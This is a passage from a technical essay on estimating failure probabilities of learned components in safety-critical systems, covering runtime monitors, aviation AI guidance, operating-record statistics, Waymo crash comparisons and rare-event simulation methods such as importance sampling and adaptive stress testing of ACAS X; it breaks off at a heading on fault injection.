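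The average miss rate covers only part of this list. It counts a miss at 85 metres the same as a miss at 70 metres, although a miss at 70 leaves almost no time to recover. It also excludes false alarms. An analyst who starts from the dangerous states can ask for measurements that match them, such as how often the alert comes too late.

These distinctions are harder to make in an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into commands. The braking system has separate stages for finding signs, counting detections and warning the crew, so an engineer can inspect the output of each stage and give each one a branch in the fault tree. If one network turned camera images into nosewheel steering commands, the tree would go straight from "aircraft leaves the taxiway" to "network gives the wrong command".

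Analysts can still write an FMEA for the network's commands. The network could steer too far, steer the wrong way, react late, repeat an old command or steer back and forth. The analysts trace each of these failures forward to its effect on the aircraft and back to the conditions that might cause it.

For the fault tree, they can divide the single event at the bottom according to the operating conditions. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

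| Condition | Share of taxi operations | Chance of a dangerous command | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun | 8% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Snow | 2% | 1 in 100 | 20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | | 29 × 10⁻⁵ |

Snow accounts for only 2% of taxi operations but more than two-thirds of the risk. Banning the system in snow would lower the average risk for the remaining operations to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing operations by condition shows where the network is weak but not why, so engineers may not know whether to change the camera, the training images or the network. The table also covers only conditions that somebody thought to include, so it may miss a hazard such as spilled hydraulic fluid hiding the painted centreline.

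### Adding a runtime monitor

Designers often add a runtime monitor, a second function that checks the network while it is in use. The monitor might compare each image with the training images and, if the image does not resemble them, notify the pilots that the alert is unavailable, so they know to take extra care.

The monitor adds an AND gate to the tree, because the pilots lose their protection without knowing it only if the network misses the sign and the monitor stays silent:

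- The sign goes unnoticed and the pilots get no warning (AND)
  - Network misses the sign (OR)
    - N: it misses 7 or more images of a familiar kind of sign
    - X: the sign is of an unfamiliar kind that defeats both functions
  - Monitor stays silent (OR)
    - H: its hardware has failed unnoticed
    - U: it wrongly accepts poor images
    - X: the sign is of an unfamiliar kind that defeats both functions

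The minimal cut sets are X, NH and NU. The unfamiliar sign alone is enough to cause the top event, as the blocked airspeed sensor was for the elevator.

It is easy to overlook X when calculating the benefit of a monitor. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000, and tests show that the monitor misses one bad image sequence in ten. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁴, half the limit. But the engineers need to know how often the monitor stays silent when the network has missed a sign, and those may be exactly the cases that are hard for both:

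| Share of the network's missed signs that the monitor also misses | Unnoticed misses per sign | Against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | A twentieth |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | Half |
| 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Equal |
| 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 times above |

The monitor has to catch at least four out of five missed signs to meet the limit. If the engineers trained the network and the monitor on the same photographs, there is little reason to assume the monitor will. The network may fail to recognise a sign in an unusual typeface that still looks normal enough for the monitor to accept.

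The overlap is also difficult to measure. If the network misses one sign in 1,000, the engineers would need about 50,000 encounters to collect 50 misses to test the monitor on. They would then probably add those images to the training data to improve the network, so the remaining misses would be of other kinds that nobody has tested the monitor on.

Failures of the monitor's hardware add little by comparison. If it has the same failure rate and 1,000-hour checks as the elevator's monitor, it is broken 0.05% of the time. Combined with the network's misses, that adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ per sign, or 1/400 of the limit, so more frequent proof tests would barely change the total.

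Making the monitor stricter increases its false warnings. If it rejects 1% of the signs the network would have handled correctly, a pilot who passes two signs per flight will see a false warning about once every 50 flights. The network misses a sign about once every 500 flights, so there would be roughly ten false warnings for every genuine one.

A monitor that uses different information from the network is less likely to fail in the same situations. For instance, it could use the aircraft's satellite position and a map of the airport to determine where a sign should be. An outdated map could still cause the monitor to fail, but it has no obvious common cause with a snow-covered sign that the network misses.

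A monitor can also track the behaviour of the whole system. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) proposes monitors that forecast a safety measure over time. For a taxiing aircraft, this could be the distance from the edge of the taxiway. Such a monitor can respond to a dangerous trend without recognising the unfamiliar image that caused it, as long as the forecast does not rely on the same faulty interpretation of the image.

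### What the guidance asks for in late 2026

Aviation authorities have drafted detailed rules for learned components but have not finished them. In Europe, EASA is working on regulations, and the industry on a technical standard.

EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had still not responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

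In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which contains its more technical guidance. According to the agency, the draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and of systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The consultation on the draft lasted ten weeks.

EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. A manufacturer should define the system's intended function and operating domain, show that its data represent that domain, and show that the network handles new inputs and disturbances. It should then connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. Once the system is in service, someone must monitor it for declining performance and changes in the data. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself,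 which matters for the braking alert because its mild severity rating depends on the pilots.

Pai tries to supply the link to the safety assessment. He observes that the existing guidance, the second issue of EASA's concept paper (2024), does not explain how to turn a safety objective into a performance requirement. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the European Rotorcraft Forum, addresses the same gap for a network with two possible outputs. The paper relates the network's measured performance to its failure modes, so that engineers can use the safety assessment to set limits on false and missed detections.

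SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, the European organisation that develops standards for aviation equipment, are writing the industry standard together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Manufacturers cannot use that issue above development assurance Level C, which covers major failure conditions. The braking alert would fit within these limits, but a network whose error could cause a catastrophe would not.

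The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing guidance and does not bind manufacturers. It separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and the two need different methods of assurance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still adapting their existing safety standards to AI.

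Road vehicles have more published guidance. Besides ISO 21448, there is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which deals specifically with AI in vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is guidance that ISO publishes before there is enough agreement for a full standard. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an object-detection network.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller recommends combining failure analysis with ISO 21448 when assessing the safety of these systems. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) also include the newer AI standards. For the braking alert, the combination would cover the failed camera, the snow-covered sign and the gap in the training images, each of which needs a different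 remedy.

Standards for AI in factories and process plants are less developed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in functional safety, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC began work on a fuller specification, TS 22440, to follow it. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, includes both TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 in a survey of documents relevant to AI. A plant owner who wants to put a neural network in a shutdown system will therefore find more advice than rules, and the hardware targets of IEC 61508 do not cover the network's mistakes.

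### Should a learned component have a failure probability?

One reason for not assigning conventional software a failure probability is that engineers would correct any error they knew about. This reason is weaker for a network. The developers of the braking alert may know that it misses 10% of images but be unable to correct every miss. They can also measure that rate within a reasonable time, whereas an error in well-tested conventional software may appear too rarely for them to measure its rate.

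Leaving the network out of the fault tree would also produce a misleading number, because the tree would include a camera that fails once in 100,000 hours and ignore a detector that misses one sign in 1,000. Pai's method at least shows the detector's contribution and gives its developers a target. He expects regulators to require such targets for learned components.

The first objection to assigning a network a single failure rate is that the rate depends on the distribution of inputs. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions such as heat and vibration, but engineers have decades of records from which to estimate those effects. For a network, a small change in the inputs can turn a rare error into a common one, and nobody may have recorded the input feature responsible. A published rate may therefore hold only for the airports and weather in which it was measured.

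An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the network never recognises one particular sign out of 1,000, an aircraft that passes that sign every morning will never get an alert there. The FAA's 2024 rule on latent failures dealt with a similar problem in hardware, where a check eventually finds the failed monitor. The network, however, will keep missing the sign until somebody notices the pattern and retrains it.

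The draft standard combines elements of both positions. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a network in service as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, though it may be qualified with known problems on record. They attribute random failure to the hardware that supports the network. But they also describe safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds, with some acceptable level of error. A network that is allowed to miss 10% of images can be "correct" only in the sense that it meets its requirements, and somebody still has to derive the 10% from a safety objective.

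It seems better to use a probability for the learned component, but only under two conditions. The probability should apply to a complete encounter, such as one approach to a sign, because a rate per image can hide a dangerous pattern. It should also come with separate results for fog, snow and each airport, so that a good average cannot make up for poor results in one of them. Within those limits, testing can establish a figure such as 2 × 10⁻⁴, which can go into a fault tree alongside the hardware failure probabilities.

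The same approach doesn't extend to a catastrophic failure condition, where the limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and no manufacturer could collect enough encounters to check it. Designers can instead build the system so that the network's errors alone can't cause a catastrophe. For example, the network can request a manoeuvre, and a simple conventional program can reject the request if the manoeuvre would take the aircraft outside fixed limits. The conventional program then needs the assurance, and it must not get the aircraft's position from the network.

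## What failure-free operation can show about rare failures

A fleet in service gathers far more experience than any test programme, but even decades without a failure cannot confirm a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose a failure happens at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn), which shrinks as the rate goes up. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

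e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a failure rate of no more than 3 in 1,000 per hour, and supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year log 4 million hours a year, so they would need 750 years. If one failure occurs in n hours, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the same fleet would need nearly 1,200 years.

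The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A fleet could fly for years with failed monitors and still have no recorded failures. Mechanics can measure the monitors' failure rate by testing them and recording the results. In the fleet that logs 90 million hours, they would find about 90 failed monitors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

### The 1993 arguments about software

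Two papers published in 1993 explain why testing can't establish such low rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing ten copies at once, about as many as Butler and Finelli thought anyone could afford, would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure.

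Fixing each error as it appears can also take too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement after each fix, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of a wrong answer was 98% per input after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years to appear.

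Designers can also have three teams write the same program separately and have the system use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

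An experiment like that can disprove independence, but it can't confirm it for very reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Testing works better for systems that seldom have to act. An emergency shutdown function at safety integrity level 3 must fail less than once in a thousand demands, and 3,000 failure-free tests support that if they are independent and resemble real emergencies. At one minute per test of the logic, engineers can finish in about 50 hours. Testing a flight control computer can't be shortened in the same way, because it processes new inputs many times a second.

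Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from what an observer is entitled to believe. If the observer knows nothing about a program beforehand, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Removing errors improves reliability less and less, because the errors that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

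Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options, relaxing the requirement or no longer trying to confirm it by experiment. Aviation has in effect taken the second by relying on development assurance. Littlewood and Strigini instead thought it unreasonable to exempt software from a numerical requirement when the rest of the system has one, and wanted engineers to admit that they could not show compliance. Neither paper shows that software always falls short of 10⁻⁹, and a program may well be that good without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

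### Driverless cars: injuries and deaths

Automated cars have an easier standard to meet than airliners, because people die much more often on the roads. In 2016 the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the 3/n rule the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

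A fleet has now nearly covered that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crash outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
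| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The last row depends on about three Waymo crashes; human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even with so few Waymo crashes.

At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes motorways and country roads.

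The injury comparison has limits too, although Waymo has taken some care over it. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. It doesn't make this last correction for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. But Waymo lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out freeways and covers no city with much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped.

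*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, made an earlier comparison after 56.7 million miles. Other researchers can also check the current figures, because Waymo takes its crash data from reports to the federal road safety agency. The comparisons are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the same streets, but weak evidence about rare systematic faults. A fault that caused a serious crash once in 500 million miles would more likely than not have not caused one yet.

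The record is also far too short to show that a fault is as rare as aviation requires. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. If a particular dangerous fault had never appeared in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft.

### Adding what the engineers already know

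*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that RAND's 95% means a fleet with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe enough. To calculate a probability for the rate, engineers need Bayesian inference, in which they start with a belief about the rate, called the prior, and update it with the operating record.

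Few engineers could justify a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that they are more likely to be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in a thousand. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

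Suppose a plant controller must not fail dangerously more than once in a million hours. From design reviews and tests, the engineers are 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 10 million. The most pessimistic prior that fits puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁶, where a bad controller is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After a million hours without a dangerous failure, the confidence that the controller meets its limit is:

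0.9 × e^(−0.1) / (0.9 × e^(−0.1) + 0.1 × e^(−1)) = 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) = 96%

The 3/n rule would require 3 million hours for its own version of 95%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about cars: if confidence is already high, the method could bring the required testing down to a feasible amount. The saving depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁷ or better | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁶ |
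|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |

If an engineer says 94% instead of 90%, the required hours fall by three-quarters, but a design review is very unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish between the two figures.

At the failure rates aviation requires, confidence in a program depends almost entirely on the prior, meaning how confident engineers were before it flew. Suppose they are 90% confident that a flight control program contains no dangerous error. If the fleet then flies 90 million hours without a failure, their confidence that the program meets the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour rises only to 91%. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that a good track record could justify a strong prior. Their formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that a company's next product will fall short even if its methods succeeded all ten times before.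 If the target was 10⁻⁹, nobody could have confirmed that those ten products met it.

Learned components make a strong prior harder to defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that a simple protection program might be free of faults but that the software of automated cars cannot be, because that software relies on imperfect machine learning. The calculation also has to allow for failures. If the controller fails once in its million hours, the most pessimistic prior would give all the good controllers a failure rate of exactly zero. The failure rules out that rate, so confidence would fall to zero. Analysts avoid this by assuming a lowest plausible rate. With a floor of 10⁻⁸ per hour, one failure would cut the engineers' confidence from 90% to about 20%.

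The method seems useful for moderate targets, where operating hours can still provide enough evidence to correct a mistaken prior. For a target of 10⁻⁹, its main benefit is making engineers write down how much they are assuming without evidence.

### When the software or the surroundings change

An operating record applies to the version of the software that produced it. A correction can introduce an error worse than the one it fixes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident in a correction except to run the changed program for a long time without failure. On the strictest view, every update resets the count of failure-free hours to zero.

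Waymo pools nearly all its miles across software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. It notes that researchers have long done the same with other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it doesn't show that the latest release is as safe as the average. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release for that.

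A fleet this large drives enough to let researchers measure the more common outcomes again soon after an update. It drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes and ten serious ones over that distance, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would be obvious within three months, though a change in the death rate would not.

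Engineers can apply some of the evidence from an old version to an updated one if they have reason to believe that the update did no harm. Suppose they are 95% confident that the old version met its limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the limit before it runs at all. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more refined versions of this argument for vehicles, which combine evidence from operation before the change with an assumption that the change was an improvement. The 90% figure is the weak point because a small edit can affect a distant part of a program, for instance by using memory that another function needs. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to the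 risk.

The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a system in stages. It starts with a few vehicles to limit the harm an undiscovered fault could do, and adds more as safe operation strengthens its predictions for the next stage.

Moving a system to a new operating domain weakens the evidence even if the software is unchanged. Suppose a system has run for a million hours without a failure, but only 1% of those hours were in snow. The record supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour overall, but only 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour in snow. If the owner moves the system to a city with snow 20% of the time, the overall limit rises twentyfold to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The old record still provides some evidence about safety in the new city, provided that the owner recorded the weather.

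### Close calls before an accident

Operating experience can also reveal danger before any accident happens. A precursor is an event that could have contributed to an accident but did not, such as a monitor failure that mechanics find during a check. In a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, mechanics would find about three dead monitors a year, while the crash that needs both failures would happen about once in 670 years. If a bad batch of components made monitors fail ten times as often, the airlines could notice within months.

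Analysts can turn a count of precursors into an accident rate only if they know how often a precursor becomes an accident, which again raises the question of independence. Some faults also give little warning. Investigators know of only three occurrences of the fault that made Qantas Flight 72 pitch down in 2008.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter following a route along the Potomac River struck an airliner that was about to land on runway 33 at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. This was not an AI accident, since people were flying both aircraft and directing the traffic. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports that investigators found no failure in the airliner's systems or in the helicopter's engines and flight controls. The collision is relevant here because the available data had already shown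 many precursors.

According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots had also filed reports, including one from a pilot on approach to runway 33 who described a helicopter whose crew confirmed they could see the airliner and then appeared to turn into its path. In the accident, the helicopter crew also said they had the airliner in sight.

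The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and no one routinely used position records to count them. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) found that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it was unaware of this. Its reporting system contained no near misses around the airport.

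A working group on helicopter traffic recognised the danger anyway and proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the probable cause, which includes the FAA's placement of the route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the available data or act on recommendations. In James Reason's terms, the route was a latent condition.

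The total of 15,214 encounters is easier to interpret after a collision than before one. It mixes routine passes with dangerous ones, because position records do not show whether the pilots had agreed to keep clear of each other by sight. Analysts who saw only that total might reasonably have asked how it compared with totals at other busy airports. The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss as routine, because they occurred about twice a month and several of the written reports described the same runway and the same kind of misunderstanding. The FAA could have acted on this evidence without knowing the probability of a collision.

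## Searching for rare failures by simulation, fault injection and formal proof

A computer can simulate situations that a fleet encounters once in decades. Ordinary random simulation is still slow to find them, because almost every simulated flight is uneventful.

Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident by running the simulation n times with random weather, traffic and equipment failures, then dividing the number of accidents by n. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 accidents, which takes about 100 million runs when p = 10⁻⁶. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in general form, with 10ʳ⁺² runs for a probability of 10⁻ʳ. Three million runs without an accident would support an upper limit of 10⁻⁶, but estimating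 the probability requires observed accidents. At one second per run, 100 million runs take a single computer more than three years, and estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with the same accuracy would take more than 3,000 years.

### Importance sampling

One way to save time is to simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. The estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

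Here I(x) is 1 if run x ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how likely the run's conditions are in reality, and q(x) is how likely they are in the simulation.

For example, an automatic landing system might fail only in severe gusts, which occur on one landing in 10,000, and then only 1% of the time. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁶ per landing. If engineers simulate 20,000 landings and put a severe gust in half of them, about 100 will fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of severe gusts divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need about 100 million landings to reach the same precision.

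The method can badly underestimate the failure probability if the system has another weakness. Suppose that on five in a million ordinary landings, the radio altimeter picks up a reflection from a parked vehicle and the system misjudges the aircraft's height. The true failure probability is then 6 × 10⁻⁶. But the engineers simulated only 10,000 ordinary landings, so there is a 95% chance that they never saw this failure. In that case, they would still report 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%, which is one-sixth of the true value.

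In the remaining 5% of cases, they would see such a failure, usually just one. Its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 10⁻⁴, which is far too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions would be correct, but a team normally does the study once. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can occur even when the simulation produces many more failures than before.

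*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error limit for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees usually depend on the largest possible weight. For the landing system, Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used to count test images, would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 2%. This bound fairly reflects what 20,000 runs can prove when nobody knows where the failures are.

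Other researchers have recently tried to choose the simulated conditions better. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to decide where to sample. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) deals with systems that, like the landing system, can fail in several separate ways. With these methods, engineers are less likely to miss a failure region, but an approximation built only from gust failures could still direct the sampling away from altimeter failures.

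### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For two aircraft on converging paths, engineers could set six levels of closeness, the last of which is a collision. If a tenth of the runs that reach one level go on to reach the next, the probability of a collision is:

P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

Whenever a run reaches a new level, the computer saves the run's state and starts several copies from there with fresh random disturbances. If the stages are independent, 5,400 runs at each of the six stages, or 32,400 in all, give a standard error of about 10%. The error is larger in practice because many copies share the same history.

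Structural reliability engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods for automated driving, recommends it for estimating how often a driving system fails in realistic traffic. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already used similar techniques, but that the many variables in a traffic scene were a major limitation.

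Splitting also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, and a latent failure such as a dead elevator monitor may not affect any such measure. It is better to start the simulation with the monitor already dead and multiply the result by the average probability of that state, which is 5 × 10⁻⁴ according to the fault tree.

### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

To fix a system, engineers need to know how it fails as well as how probable failure is. Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS.

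At each step of a simulated encounter, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as one pilot starting to descend. It then receives a score for the whole run:

- Σ log p(xₜ) + R, if the aircraft nearly collide
- Σ log p(xₜ) − d, if they do not

Here p(xₜ) is the likelihood of the disturbance at step t, R is a bonus for finding a failure, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so common manoeuvres score better than rare ones. The distance d lets the program improve its choices before it has found any failure. The program needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so Lee and colleagues could test the FAA's software without seeing its internal workings.

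A near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

In one case, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs.

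Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the program then steered the aircraft towards each other, so the 18% does not measure the risk of collision. An unsuccessful search also does not show that an encounter is safe, because the program may have missed a failure.

The simulator also made some failures look more likely than they are, because it left out the early traffic alerts that would discourage pilots from making sudden manoeuvres. Other failures looked less likely because its sensors were perfect and its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. Only the pilots' own manoeuvres were random, so the search could not have found a latent equipment failure. Engineers could include such failures by treating a failed sensor as another disturbance with its own probability.

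The FAA's plain simulations, whose results Lee and colleagues reproduce, show how much a probability can depend on the simulated traffic:

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | Near-collision probability with TCAS | With ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6 million | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻² |

ACAS X did better than TCAS in every set of encounters, so the comparison is fairly convincing. But the probability for TCAS varies by a factor of nearly 190 between sets. More runs would not reduce that difference, because it comes from the choice of encounters.

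Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that only one of the two systems handled safely. From 10 of 2,700 starting positions, they found near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not TCAS, and from 22 they found near-collisions that occurred with TCAS but not ACAS X. These results fit the table and gave the developers specific cases in which the new system was worse.

### Dense reinforcement learning for automated cars

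In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a similar search to estimate a crash rate. They trained a neural network to control the cars around an automated car. These cars drive normally most of the time, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task, making the automated car crash as often as possible, because very few moments of driving affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues removed the uninformative moments, which made up 99.3% of the training data, and the network then learned to cause crashes. They call this method dense reinforcement learning.

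In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed on about 1.6 in 10 million runs in natural traffic and on 0.32% of runs in traffic controlled by a neural network, about 20,000 times as often. They weighted each crash by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of its probability in natural traffic to its probability in the controlled traffic, and got the same crash rate as in natural traffic, within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, a reduction of about 2,100 times.

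This result is strong because Feng and colleagues checked it against 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic. They claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the evidence for the upper end is weaker. It comes from a real car driven among virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other. The comparison figures for natural traffic, 25 million and 21 million tests, must be calculations because nobody could drive that many tests on a track. There was therefore no full set of natural results to check the crash rates against. The speed-up also counts only tests, not the time spent training the network.

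Under-coverage occurred in one version of the training, in which Feng and colleagues collected data with the same policy that they were training. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The researchers could detect the error because they knew the rate in natural traffic. Engineers would have no known rate for comparison if a failure had a probability of 10⁻⁹.

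The simulation varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not the weather, so an estimate can be unbiased for the simulated traffic and still be wrong for a wet road at night.

### Fault injection

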